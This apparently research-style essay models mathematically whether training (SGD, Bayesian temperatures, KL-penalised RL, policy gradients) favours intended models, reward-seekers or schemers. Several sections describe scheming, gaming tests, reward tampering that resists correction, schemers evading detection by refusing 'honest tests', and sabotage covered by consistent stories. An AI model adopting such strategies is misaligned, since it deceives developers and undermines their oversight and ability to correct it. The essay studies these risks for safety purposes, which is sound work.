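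At ε = 0.001 and σ = 1, the running example's loss gap then counts for 3.2 nats with batches of 256 and 4.5 nats with batches of 512. The batch size would have to reach about 120,000 to cancel the prior gap. A step size of 0.001 does not mean the same thing in Adam as in SGD, so these numbers show how the formula behaves, not which optimiser has the higher effective temperature in practice. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so limits the spread, however large the noise becomes.

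*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* reports a result that seems to conflict with the square-root rule. Researchers briefly cut ε/B to a sixteenth while training a language model with Adam. The ratio of gradient noise to gradient rose about sixteenfold, whether they changed the step size, the batch size or both. Under the square-root rule, changing the batch size should have a weaker effect. However, the change lasted only 100 to 1,500 steps, and Adam's running measure takes about 1,000 steps to adjust fully, so it may not have had enough time.

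### What a settled process leaves of the prior

If training settles into equilibrium, the result no longer depends on the starting point set by earlier training. So if the intended model's 69.3-nat lead came from earlier training on human text, that lead would disappear.

One is the volume of a basin, the region around one minimum. Chaudhari and Soatto show that once SGD has settled, it behaves like Bayesian inference with a uniform prior over parameter settings. In the equal-noise case of Smith and Le, the chance of finding the network in a given basin is proportional to the probability density summed over the whole basin, so wide basins have an advantage over narrow ones with the same loss. If the intended model's basin were 10% wider than the training-gaming model's in each of 727 directions, its volume would be 1.1^727 times as large, again a lead of 69.3 nats.

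The other is regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters. Developers add this penalty to the loss, so βn multiplies it too. Lowering the temperature increases the weight on the penalty and on the fit to the data by the same factor, and only volume loses influence.

The calculation with batches of 256 is hard to apply because a short run from a pretrained model keeps the prior but may never reach the temperature in the formula, and a run long enough to reach it loses the prior. For most real runs, β is better understood as an exchange rate between loss and prior that has to be measured.

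### The cold posterior effect

Researchers also report temperatures for Bayesian neural networks, but they use them to sample many networks from a posterior and average their predictions. Wenzel and colleagues sampled from exp(−U/T), where U is the total log loss minus the log prior. Ordinary Bayesian inference has T = 1. At T = 0.01, every example counts a hundred times, and so does the prior, whereas the temperature in the Gibbs posterior used here doesn't scale the prior.

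An image classifier's accuracy on new images improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and at T = 0.0001 it was still better than at T = 1. For a classifier of film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. At T = 1, the averaged predictions of both classifiers were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Wenzel and colleagues named the improvement at temperatures below 1 the cold posterior effect.

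They tested several explanations for why the best temperature was below 1. In small networks, a more exact sampling method gave similar results to theirs, so sampling error seemed an unlikely cause. The best temperature also stayed below 1 for every batch size from 32 to 256. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because networks drawn at random from it assigned almost all images to the same few classes. But the best temperature was still below 1 when they made the prior wider or narrower.

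Later work has not settled the matter. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that averaging at T = 1 beat both ordinary training and an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. It attributes the effect mainly to data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data, such as flipped images) and reports no effect without it. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites an experiment in which the effect persisted even after researchers properly built augmentation into the probability model. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that the effect depends on the network's architecture.

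Other studies suggest that a cold posterior can compensate for a fault elsewhere. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that when a popular shortcut treats all the parameters as independent, the right cold temperature can recover the predictions of the exact posterior. In *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026), the best temperature for a type of image-generating network was cold when the prior was narrow and warm when it was wide. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that colder posteriors were associated with higher scores in simple video games. It also cites a proof that the temperature does not affect the quality of predictions under several conditions, including a large sample.

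All these results concern the temperature that predicts best, not the one at which an ordinary training run selects a model. Taking T = 0.01 from the film-review experiment and setting β = 100 in the running example would make the loss gap count for 10,000 nats, but there is no evidence that the gap has that much influence in training. Smith and Le's best batch size also corresponds to a temperature chosen for its predictions. Tuning step and batch sizes for accuracy may bring the two temperatures closer together, but developers also tune them for speed and cost.

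### Three ways to calibrate β

The method that needs the least computation estimates β from the settings of the run. Mandt and colleagues calculated the step size at which SGD comes closest to sampling from the ordinary Bayesian posterior. In the notation used here, it is 2B/(nσ²), with σ² averaged over all directions. For a million examples, batches of 256 and σ² = 1, this is 0.000512. The actual step size is 0.001, so β is 0.000512/0.001 = 0.512. Researchers can estimate σ² during training by repeatedly comparing the gradient of one example with that of its whole batch. This method measures how far SGD spreads around one minimum, and it depends on all the assumptions above.

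Sadrtdinov and colleagues drop the assumption of equal noise and measure the tradeoff between loss and entropy once a run has settled. But entropy is very hard to estimate in so many dimensions, and they used only a rough estimate. They also tested only plain SGD at one batch size, so their temperatures don't apply to a language model trained with Adam.

The most relevant method for questions about scheming is to observe which solutions training produces and make the kind of comparison that Bissiri and colleagues describe. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a company fine-tunes a pretrained coding model 200 times on 10,000 examples, with a different random order each time. It adjusts the scoring so that a harmless habit, such as ending every function with a comment, lowers the total loss by 4 nats in half the runs and by 8 nats in the rest. The habit appears in 10 of the 100 runs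 where it lowers the loss by 4 nats, and in 90 of the 100 where it lowers the loss by 8.

The log odds rise from −2.20 to 2.20, a change of 4.39 nats for 4 extra nats of loss advantage, so β = 4.39/4 = 1.10. Random variation in the counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.87 to 1.33. The odds are even at a loss advantage of 6 nats, which implies a prior gap of 6 × 1.10, or 6.6 nats, against the habit. This estimate includes the effects of Adam, shrinking step sizes and early stopping, because every run used them. But it applies to only one habit in one kind of run. Habits that are easy to learn and motives that would take thousands of steps to form may have different values of β.

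The company also has to extrapolate its estimate from 10,000 examples to a million. If β stays at 1.10, the mean gap of 0.0001 adds 110 nats to the log posterior odds. If βn stays the same, as in a settled run of SGD with unchanged settings, β falls to 0.011 and the gap adds 1.1 nats. The rule that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to small transformers lies between these two cases. Repeating the experiment with 100,000 examples would show which assumption is closer for this model.

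### Reporting a range

Until someone runs such an experiment, analyses should use a range of β. They should report the number of examples, the optimiser and the method used to obtain the range, because a value of β alone could refer to very different multipliers. They should also report the break-even β (the prior gap in nats divided by the total loss gap), above which the posterior favours training-gaming.

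The next table uses the range from 0.011 to 1.10 for β and the running example's total loss gap of 100 nats. The last column gives the probability that β is above the break-even value, assuming β is log-uniform over this range, so that it is as likely to lie between 0.011 and 0.11 as between 0.11 and 1.10.

| Prior gap favouring the intended model | Break-even β | Log odds of training-gaming at β = 0.011 | Log odds of training-gaming at β = 1.10 | Probability that β is above break-even |
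|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.069 | −5.8 | 102.9 | 60% |
| 100 bits | 0.693 | −68.2 | 40.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 bits | 6.93 | −692 | −583 | 0% |

For a 1,000-bit prior gap, the company can report that the intended model wins throughout the range, so a better estimate of β within it would not change the answer. For a 100-bit gap, it should report that the intended model wins when β is below 0.693, which covers most of the range, and loses above that. If the company gave only the log odds at the middle of the range, where β is 0.11, readers would see a 58-nat lead for the intended model that looks decisive, and would not learn that there is a one-in-ten probability that β is high enough for the other model to win.

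## Doing the calculation for reinforcement learning

A KL penalty in reinforcement learning penalizes the model for moving its output distribution away from its starting distribution, and the penalty's coefficient corresponds to 1/β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that the best possible result of such training is a Gibbs posterior. However, its prior is over outputs rather than kinds of model, which changes the calculation in several ways.

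### A penalty that sets the temperature

For a given prompt, let π₀(x) be the probability of output x under the starting model, π(x) its probability under the trained model, and r(x) its reward. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(x) × r(x) − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀), summing over all outputs.

The coefficient τ is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of reward. Korbak and colleagues write it as β, but it is a temperature, so in the notation used here β = 1/τ. Apart from the sign, J is the same compromise between loss and prior as F, with −r(x) as the loss, so the derivation for F also shows that J is highest when π is the Gibbs posterior

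π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that it is also the standard justification for variational inference, a way of approximating Bayesian posteriors.

When the reward is a log probability, the result is ordinary Bayesian inference. For example, if r(x) is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then at τ = 1, π* is the starting model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. An absolute ban on swearing gives hard conditioning, where texts with swear words get zero probability and the rest keep their relative probabilities. As τ falls towards zero, π* puts all its probability on the highest-reward outputs. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

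To compare strategies, we can add up the probabilities of all the outputs that follow each one. If every output of strategy A earns one reward and every output of strategy B another, then

log odds of A over B = starting log odds + (reward of A − reward of B) / τ.

Suppose the starting model games the tests in 1 response for every 10,000 honest ones, and gaming earns 0.1 more reward. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the worked examples below. At τ = 0.01, the reward advantage multiplies the odds of gaming by e^10, or about 22,000, so gaming responses outnumber honest ones by 2.2 to 1. At τ = 0.05, it multiplies the odds by only e^2, and there are still only about 7 gaming responses for every 10,000 honest ones. The break-even value of τ, at which the two are equally common, is 0.1 / ln 10,000, or about 0.011. Halving τ from 0.02 to 0.01 therefore raises gaming from about 1.5%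 of responses to 69%.

Korbak and colleagues mention a result that their account did not explain: in one set of training runs, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula predicts this in at least one simple case. If rewards under the starting model follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average reward under π* is σ²/τ higher and the divergence is σ²/(2τ²), so the gain is σ × √(2 × KL). This only weakly supports the formula, because other processes could produce the same curve. Korbak and colleagues also warn that π* may be a distribution that no setting of the network's parameters can produce.

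### How the same average lead can give different results

The calculation assumed that every honest response earned 0.1 less than every gaming response. With a pass-or-fail reward, gaming responses can average 0.1 more than honest ones in other ways, and the optimum depends on how the gap arises.

Suppose that on each task nine in ten honest responses pass, and all gaming responses do. At τ = 0.01, the optimum almost eliminates the failing responses and leaves the relative probabilities of the passing ones unchanged. The odds of gaming therefore rise by a factor of only 1/0.9, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.1 in 10,000. The starting model already produces many honest responses that pass, so training can raise the reward by making those more common.

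Suppose instead that honest responses always pass on nine tasks in ten and never pass on the tenth, perhaps because its test is wrong. On the nine tasks, the odds of gaming stay at 1 in 10,000. On the tenth, the lead is 1, which multiplies the odds by e^100, so the optimum games that task almost every time. It resembles the intended model with an exception more than a model that games everywhere.

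However, a network may be unable to choose a strategy separately for each task. If it must make one choice for all tasks, the odds depend on the average lead across tasks and are again 2.2 to 1. There is evidence for both behaviours. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can route different problems to different strategies from the model's earlier training. By contrast, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered questions with label A and refused those with label B, while Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on label A alone, the model answered as Alice almost every time, whatever the label. Its accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero, although the underlying questions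 were the same.

In the leap-year example, one of 1,000 tasks has a wrong test, so the reward-seeker's average lead is 0.001. The prior favors the intended model by 1,024 to 1. With a single choice for all tasks and τ = 0.01, the lead adds 0.1 nats to the reward-seeker's log odds, and the intended model stays ahead by 927 to 1. If there is instead a separate choice for each task, the model almost always writes the special case for 1900 and otherwise behaves as before.

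The number of tasks does not appear in either calculation. In the earlier version of the Gibbs posterior, a thousand times more data of the same quality multiplied the loss gap's influence by a thousand. Here the optimum is the same for a thousand tasks as for a million with the same share of wrong tests, because the penalty applies to the average response and does not shrink as data is added. More data can only bring the model closer to that optimum.

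### Training time as β

Developers can also train without a penalty on the distance from the starting model. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using an explicit penalty often differs little in practice from stopping once the model reaches a given KL divergence from the starting model. This may be because the length of training can itself act as β.

The natural policy gradient, a variant of gradient ascent that measures each step by how far the output distribution moves, shows this most clearly. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives its update for a simple model with a separate parameter for each action. Each step multiplies the probability of an action by exp(η × value), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For a task with a single decision, the value is the expected reward. After k steps,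 the log odds of gaming have risen by k × η × its reward lead. With η = 0.1, a thousand steps give kη = 100, the same as a penalty coefficient of 0.01, and gaming again reaches 2.2 to 1. The penalised run settles there, but this one continues, and after two thousand steps gaming is ahead by about 49,000 to 1.

As the steps become very small, the update turns into the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use for populations of competing types. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, give it in this form:

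rate of change of p(A) = p(A) × (reward of A − average reward).

A type that does better than average grows, and one that does worse shrinks. Dividing by p(A) gives the rate of change of ln p(A). Subtracting the same expression for B removes the average reward and leaves

rate of change of the log odds of A over B = reward of A − reward of B.

The log odds therefore rise by the reward lead times the training time, where training time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. If gaming starts at odds of 1 to 10,000, it reaches even odds after a training time of ln 10,000, or about 9.2, divided by the reward lead. With a lead of 0.1, that is 92 units. The odds of gaming are about 1.5 to 100 if the run stops after 50 units, and about 330 to 1 if it continues to 150.

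### Slow growth from a rare start

Ordinary gradient ascent behaves differently. Suppose a model has one parameter, z, equal to the log odds of gaming over honest work, and let p be the probability of gaming. The average reward is a constant plus p × lead, and its gradient gives

rate of change of z = lead × p × (1 − p).

The extra factor p × (1 − p) is about 1/10,000 at the start, so z initially rises 10,000 times more slowly than under replicator dynamics. Going from 1 in 10,000 to even odds takes 10,018 divided by the lead, compared with 9.2 divided by the lead under replicator dynamics. Barzdukas and colleagues analyse a softmax with a separate parameter for each strategy, which makes the log odds move twice as fast, halving the time. The speed still depends on p in the same way.

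| Starting odds of gaming | Replicator dynamics: time to even odds | Gradient ascent on z: time to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 14.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,014 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 10,018 |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 | 1,000,028 |
| 1 in 2^100 | 69.3 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The times in the table are for a reward lead of 1, and a lead of 0.1 makes them all ten times longer. In the middle column, the time grows with the logarithm of the starting odds, as the Gibbs posterior implies. In the last column, it grows with the odds themselves, so no single β converts training time into weight against the prior. A prior advantage therefore takes far longer to overcome under gradient ascent than its size in nats suggests.

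Barzdukas and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on a softmax still ends with all the probability on the strategies with the highest average reward, if training runs long enough. The two kinds of training therefore end with the same result but differ in how long a rare strategy takes to become dominant, which can decide the outcome of a real run of limited length.

*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) explains the slowness. When the model samples a response that scores A above average, the response's own parameter rises by η × (1 − P) × A, where P is the response's probability. For a rare response, this is close to η × A. Each appearance of the gaming strategy therefore has a large effect, but the strategy appears only once in about 10,000 responses. Unlike the natural gradient, ordinary gradient ascent does not compensate for this rarity.

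GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, compares several responses to the same prompt and usually divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight games the test and the seven honest ones earn identical rewards, the gaming response is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average whether its lead is 0.1 or 0.001. Both leads therefore produce the same update, although the strategy still has to appear in the group first. The size of the lead matters again if the honest responses differ a lot in reward.

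The research group Geodesic simulated a case close to the coding example. In this toy setup, the model can fail a task for no reward, attempt it honestly for an average reward of 0.8 because it can solve only 80% of the tasks, or use a hack that always earns 1. Training shifted the model towards the hack when the hack and the honest attempt started out equally likely. When the hack started out much rarer, the model first settled on honest attempts and moved to the hack only with longer training.

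Those results use the exact gradient. When Geodesic estimated it from small samples, as real training does, runs from the same starting point ended in different places. Some starting points that led to honest work under the exact gradient led to the hack in some sampled runs, because a few early samples contained it. Geodesic stresses that toy models like these do not prove that language models behave the same way. They do show that a low starting probability of the hack protects the intended behaviour less reliably in a sampled run than the table suggests, at least while the hack is common enough to appear occasionally in the samples.

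### Reward-seeking across many environments

So far the reward lead has been fixed. In practice a model also gets better at whichever strategy it uses, so the lead changes during training. *Physics of RL* gives a toy model of this, in which each training response either involves reasoning about how to get reward or doesn't. Its term "reward-seeking" covers models that pursue reward for its own sake or as a means to another goal, so it includes schemers.

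Four kinds of quantity describe each environment, which is a type of task with its own scoring:

- propensity, the probability p that a response involves reward-seeking reasoning;
- skill, the average reward of responses with such reasoning (s) and of those without it (l, the "local skill");
- learnability, how quickly training can change the propensity and each skill;
- transfer, how much a change in one environment carries over to another.

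The average reward in an environment is

p × s + (1 − p) × l.

Training raises the propensity when s is greater than l and lowers it when s is smaller. Each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it, and both can eventually reach the maximum reward. Changes in other environments add to these effects in proportion to how much they transfer. The post compares the result to replicator dynamics in which the skills also change.

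In a single environment, a rare habit of reward-seeking can take over if it starts with a higher skill and the local skill improves slowly. It can also take over with no initial advantage if its own skill improves fast enough. If the local skill catches up before reward-seeking takes over, the propensity for reward-seeking stops rising.

Adding environments can change whether reward-seeking or local skills prevail. The post considers a case in which reward-seeking reasoning transfers well between environments and local skills hardly transfer at all. Every environment then strengthens reward-seeking, while each local skill has to improve separately. The lower the starting probability of reward-seeking, the more environments it takes for it to overtake local skills, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

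A simplified calculation shows how such a line can arise. Suppose reward-seeking starts at odds of 1 in 10,000 and earns 0.2 more than the local skills, which catch up after 100 units of time. Each environment contributes 0.2 × 100 = 20 towards the total of 10,018 that gradient ascent on z requires, so it takes about 500 environments to reach even odds. If the starting odds are 1 in 100,000, it takes about 5,000. Dividing the starting odds by ten multiplies the number of environments by about ten, which gives a straight line on logarithmic scales. Under replicator dynamics, the required totals would be only 9.2 and 11.5, so a single environment would be enough in both cases. The number of environments needed to offset a low prior therefore depends heavily on how the training algorithm treats rare behaviour.

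The post also reports simulations of up to 10,000 environments with varying starting skills and degrees of similarity. The same pattern appeared, as long as reward-seeking had a higher skill on average and transferred no worse than the local skills did. Nobody has shown that these conditions hold for large language models. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) provides some evidence for transfer in general. It found that two models represented quite different inputs in similar ways, so rewarding a word in one context also tends to raise its probability in others. This does not show that a habit of thinking about graders spreads more easily than a habit of writing good code.

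*Physics of RL* describes its assumptions as possibly unrealistic. It assumes that a response either contains reward-seeking reasoning or does not, and that one number captures the model's tendency to reason this way. Transfer effects are assumed to add up, and all environments to run in parallel, with no progression from easy to hard. The last assumption is that getting better at ordinary work does not help the model when it reasons about reward, and vice versa. According to the post, letting reward-seeking responses benefit from local skill, one natural way to relax this assumption, would make reward-seeking more likely to win.

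Readers of the post disagreed about what was missing. One wanted the calculation to include the resources each skill takes to learn. If a single reward-seeking skill can replace many local ones, training might favour it because it takes fewer resources, whatever its starting weight. But if reward-seeking works only by drawing on local skill in each environment, learning it takes extra resources, and improving the local skill directly would be better. This is close to the dispute about description length, which was about how much extra machinery a schemer needs. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also generalises across environments without being reward-seeking, so an advantage for general skills doesn't necessarily favour reward-seeking.

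Another reader liked the idea of learnability but doubted that it favours reward-seeking. Thinking about reward might lead a model to try more effective strategies, but a drive specific to one context might make the best strategies in that context easier to notice and learn. A third reader asked whether a model needs to think about reward to look aligned. A model whose goal differs slightly from its developers' goal might score well just by pursuing its own goal.

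### Strategies that never appear

All these calculations give some growth to every strategy with a starting probability above zero, but in real training the model learns only from the responses it produces. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) shows this limit for a language model that writes by gradually filling in masked text, where only the paths it samples receive direct gradient signal. The same limit appears in formal accounts of how traits spread, such as the Price equation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) and the decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

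Suppose a strategy has a starting probability of 2^−100, which matches the prior gap in the example of a million graded answers. If a company samples a billion responses, the chance that even one of them follows the strategy is about 1 in 10²¹. Training can only reward responses that are sampled, so the strategy's lead of 0.1 will almost certainly have no effect. In the Bayesian formula, however, the lead is worth 100 nats at τ = 0.001, as in that example, so the strategy again wins by 21 trillion to 1. The formula correctly describes the best distribution under the penalty, but the training run will almost certainly not reach it.

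Training a model to match the Gibbs distribution directly doesn't solve the problem. Ahmadi and colleagues train toward a distribution of exactly this form, and their method improved on the original model in every mathematics and coding setting they tested. But they draw five responses per prompt from the model being trained, and no realistic number of draws would include an output with probability 2^−100.

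The number of samples therefore sets a rough cutoff. A billion responses contain, on average, about one example of a strategy with a starting probability of 2^−30. A reward lead can slowly help strategies well above that probability, but not those far below it. A penalty coefficient or training length that looks dangerous under the log-odds rule may therefore be harmless for a strategy below the cutoff.

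For reinforcement learning, the relevant number is the probability that the model samples a given kind of reasoning, which can't be read off a prior gap in description length. A schemer's algorithm might take 100 bits more to write down than the intended model's, but a model trained on many stories about cheating on tests may still reason like a cheat once in 10,000 responses. Developers can also measure the sampling probability more easily. If they inspect 3 million responses and find no case of a certain kind of reasoning, they can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 1 in a million, provided the inspection would have recognised it.

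It may be hard to recognise, because a response can look the same whatever motive produced it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* distinguishes exploring actions from exploring motivations, which are the persistent internal features behind a model's choices. Reward can only act on motivations that are at work when the model acts. A schemer's motive might be absent from the samples even when the gaming actions are common, because the model games for some simpler reason. Conversely, the essay warns that a capable model aware of its training could steer its own exploration by producing high-reward responses that carry the motives it prefers.

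### Reaching a rare strategy by steps

A strategy that is out of reach at the start can become reachable later, because training changes which responses the model samples. Suppose the path from honest work to a general policy of gaming has ten stages. At each stage, the next step has odds of 1 in 1,024 and adds 0.01 to the reward. Multiplying the odds gives 2^−100 for the whole path, and the total lead in reward is 0.1. But once the model reaches a stage, the next step is common enough to appear in a sample of a few thousand responses. By the formula for gradient ascent on z, a single step reaches even odds in about 104,000 units of time, so ten steps take roughly a million. Going straight to the final strategy would take about 10³¹ units.

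In the coding example, a model might first read the test file to find out what to name a function. It might then learn to follow the tests where they contradict the task description, then to read the tests first and ignore the description, and then to look for signs of how its work will be scored in tasks without a test file. Each habit makes the next more likely, and each could earn a little more reward on some tasks. A reader of *Physics of RL* sketched a more extreme version, in which an agent accidentally tampers with its own reward in a small way. Training reinforces the tampering, so the agent does more of it, and eventually it reliably sets the reward very high and stops anyone from changing it back, without needing to plan ahead at any stage.

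A strategy can also spread by transfer between environments. It may never appear in one environment but be fairly common in another, where the tests are easier to exploit. If reward in the second environment strengthens the habit everywhere, the model may begin to try it in the first as well. Varied training could therefore matter even if it gave reward-seeking no advantage in skill.

Training can follow a path only if reward rises at nearly every stage. A model that begins to think about its grader may at first waste effort or guess wrong, and so earn less reward than it would through honest work. Suppose the fourth of the ten steps lowers the reward by 0.01. Training will then make that step rarer and won't reach the later steps, even if the tenth would earn far more than the start. The AI that gave up a reward trick after a few early penalties got stuck this way. The Bayesian formula compares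 only the two ends of the path, so a drop in reward along the way doesn't affect its result.

Someone who expects reinforcement learning to produce gaming needs a plausible series of intermediate habits, an estimate of how often the model would try each one, and a reason to think each improves on the last. Showing that the final strategy scores well is not enough. For scheming, the series also has to include a change of motive. A reward-seeker that starts to want influence after deployment earns no more reward than it did before, so the reward lead for that step is zero.

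## Deciding between hypotheses with equal loss

In the example of a million graded answers, the grader's mistakes favour a reward-seeker and a schemer equally, so the prior still determines which is more likely. A large enough collection of habits, each suited to one kind of task, could also earn nearly the same reward, making it a third candidate.

### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris published their behavioral selection model in December 2025 to organise such candidates. Its basic unit is a cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences the AI's actions. One way to measure that influence is to remove the pattern from the network and calculate the KL divergence between the action probabilities with and without it. A motivation is a pattern that favours whatever actions the AI expects to lead to some outcome. The outcome can be long-term power or just a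 closing bracket after an opening one, so the definition covers habits as well as goals.

The model's predictions combine selection by behaviour with an implicit prior, which covers everything else. For selection, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph. A simplified version for their coding agent looks like this:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward on the episode → influence through deployment → long-term power

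We judge a motive by finding its goal on the graph and asking whether a model that competently pursued that goal would increase its own influence. Suppose a model's goal is a high number in the file where developers log rewards. If it edits the file without changing the reward that training uses, it gains no influence. But if its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged number and the training reward, training strengthens it. So the success of this motive depends on what the model can do.

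Three families of motives do as well as possible on this graph. Fitness-seekers want influence through deployment itself, or a close cause of it such as reward. Schemers want something that this influence leads to. "Optimal kludges" combine motives aimed at earlier points on the graph, such as passing erroneous tests and pleasing the reward model, in the proportions that earn the highest reward. Some of these motives are active only in certain contexts. For example, Anthropic researchers produced a model that cares about exploiting its reward when coding but behaves as intended in chat. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that rarely schemes, has schemed for animal welfare in some contexts and for long-run harmlessness in others.

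Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) divides the first family further. A return-on-the-action seeker wants the sum of later rewards that training will credit to its current action. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, it behaves exactly like a reward-seeker, so their losses are again equal. A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the model doing the work after release, and would give up reward for that. Developers could distinguish it from a reward-seeker with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer a high reward for harmful or unproductive behaviour. A reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers will then try to remove the tendency, while an influence-seeker would refuse so that it isn't detected.

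Details of the algorithm can break some of these ties. Many reinforcement learning algorithms limit how much one step can change an action's probability, usually to about 20%. Beyond that limit, a higher return adds no influence, so a motive that gives up ordinary returns for an occasional huge one may lose to one that aims directly at influence.

Mallen and Shlegeris advise treating a prediction as a sample from a posterior, and when several motives have equal loss, reinforcement would not single one out anyway. They add that more training eventually outweighs some parts of the prior, such as tendencies learned from human text, but not others, such as the decay of unused parts of the network. Between two motives with exactly equal loss, however, even an advantage from human text would last unless training continued long enough to erase the effect of its starting point.

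### What might favour one motive over another

A single goal that applies everywhere has an advantage over a collection of habits, because each new kind of task may require a new habit. When a model has no suitable habit but has learned what would score well, training strengthens whichever general motive leads it to use that knowledge. Elliott and colleagues suggest that acquiring resources or control may be one such general pattern, simpler to represent than many tailored policies.

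Barzdukas and colleagues observed selection for breadth in a larger version of their experiment. The model began as a mixture of 20 policies, only one of which answered all three types of question used in reinforcement learning. That policy's probability rose to 1. The model's accuracy on the three other types of question fell to zero, although they required the same abilities. However, the other 19 policies earned less reward, so the broad policy was selected through the loss term and not through a prior preference for generality.

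A set of habits that covers every task would not have that disadvantage. Developers might use only a handful of reward functions, and then one habit for each would be enough. Habits are also fast, because the model can act without first working out what training will reward. Reward-seekers and schemers could use the same habits as shortcuts, but they would need to recognise when to override them.

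More possible goals lead to scheming than to fitness-seeking, which favours schemers. The main points in favour of fitness-seekers are that schemers have to do extra reasoning and that the circuitry that makes them schemers may decay. A schemer needs something equivalent to the rule "seek reward only while it serves my goal". Redwood Research argues that if training never uses this rule, it may decay and leave a fitness-seeker. Carlsmith describes a similar process, in which a model stores the conclusion "do well in training" to avoid working it out again, and training then keeps the conclusion but discards the goal that led to it.

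Unused circuitry decays at a rate that depends on the settings of the run. At each step, weight decay in AdamW multiplies a parameter that receives no gradient by 1 − (step size × decay coefficient). For example, with a step size of 0.001 and a coefficient of 0.1, the parameter shrinks to 37% of its original size in 10,000 steps and to less than 1% in 50,000. With the same coefficient and a step size of 0.000001, it loses only 0.1% in 10,000 steps. Circuitry that the model also uses for ordinary planning would keep receiving gradients, so it might not decay at all.

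The same argument counts against some fitness-seekers. Redwood Research notes that an influence-seeker's readiness to give up reward might also decay, because training on reward alone never requires it. Evaluations before release could preserve both this readiness and a schemer's caution, so decay does not clearly favour influence-seekers over schemers.

Carlsmith also considers whether a schemer might be worse at the task. The comparison is between two people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years, one because they love it and the other for a payment at the end, to spend on making paperclips. We would probably expect the first to develop better habits and tastes for the work. Carlsmith finds the comparison speculative and gives it little weight, partly because people with purely instrumental motives often work very effectively.

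### A small cost against a 10-bit lead

Suppose, for illustration, that schemers start with a 10-bit lead over reward-seekers in the prior, which is 6.93 nats, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. The lead might come from simpler goals, or from there being 1,024 equally weighted long-term goals for each way of wanting reward. Suppose also that a schemer's extra reasoning raises its loss by 0.00001 nats on each of 1,000,000 examples.

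The total cost is 10 nats, so at β = 1 the log odds of the schemer over the reward-seeker are

6.93 − 10 = −3.07 nats,

or about 22 to 1 against the schemer. The next table gives the log odds in nats for other costs and temperatures.

| Reasoning cost per example | Total cost | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | −3.1 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
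| 0.0001 | 100 | −93.1 | −43.1 | −3.1 |

This is the same calculation that counted against the intended model, except that the prior gap and the loss gap are both a tenth as large. If a grader's rare mistakes can outweigh a strong prior for the intended model, then a tiny increase in loss from a schemer's reasoning can also outweigh its advantage in simplicity.

The prediction is still uncertain because it depends on β. When the schemer's loss is 0.00001 nats higher than the reward-seeker's, the schemer's probability against the reward-seeker is about 4% if β = 1 and 87% if β = 0.5.

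### How much would scheming cost?

Carlsmith makes a rough estimate by supposing that a network can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and that a schemer needs ten of them to decide to game the training. The schemer then uses 0.1% of the available computation for something other than earning reward. Carlsmith generously estimates that a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the network's parameters. His best guess is that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

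Percentages of computation and parameters don't convert directly into nats. But suppose the mean loss is 0.1 nats per example, and losing 0.1% of the computation raises it by 0.01%. The increase is then 0.00001 nats per example, as in the calculation above. This increase could be almost zero if the model reasons about its goal in parallel with its work, or if it stores the decision to game the training.

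A schemer may also have to check repeatedly whether it is safe to act against its developers. Carlsmith compares this to deciding whether to steal in a surveillance state where the police keep setting traps. A schemer that checks too much does worse at its tasks, while one that waits too long may help its developers close off its opportunities. If it also sabotages work before it can escape, it has to invent cover stories that stay consistent under investigation, whereas an innocent person can just report what happened.

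Mistakes could add far more to a schemer's loss than the reasoning itself does. Suppose a schemer wrongly concludes that it is no longer in training and gives the right answer a probability of 0.1%, where a reward-seeker would have been nearly certain. That one example adds 6.9 nats to its loss, which almost exactly cancels the 10-bit lead.

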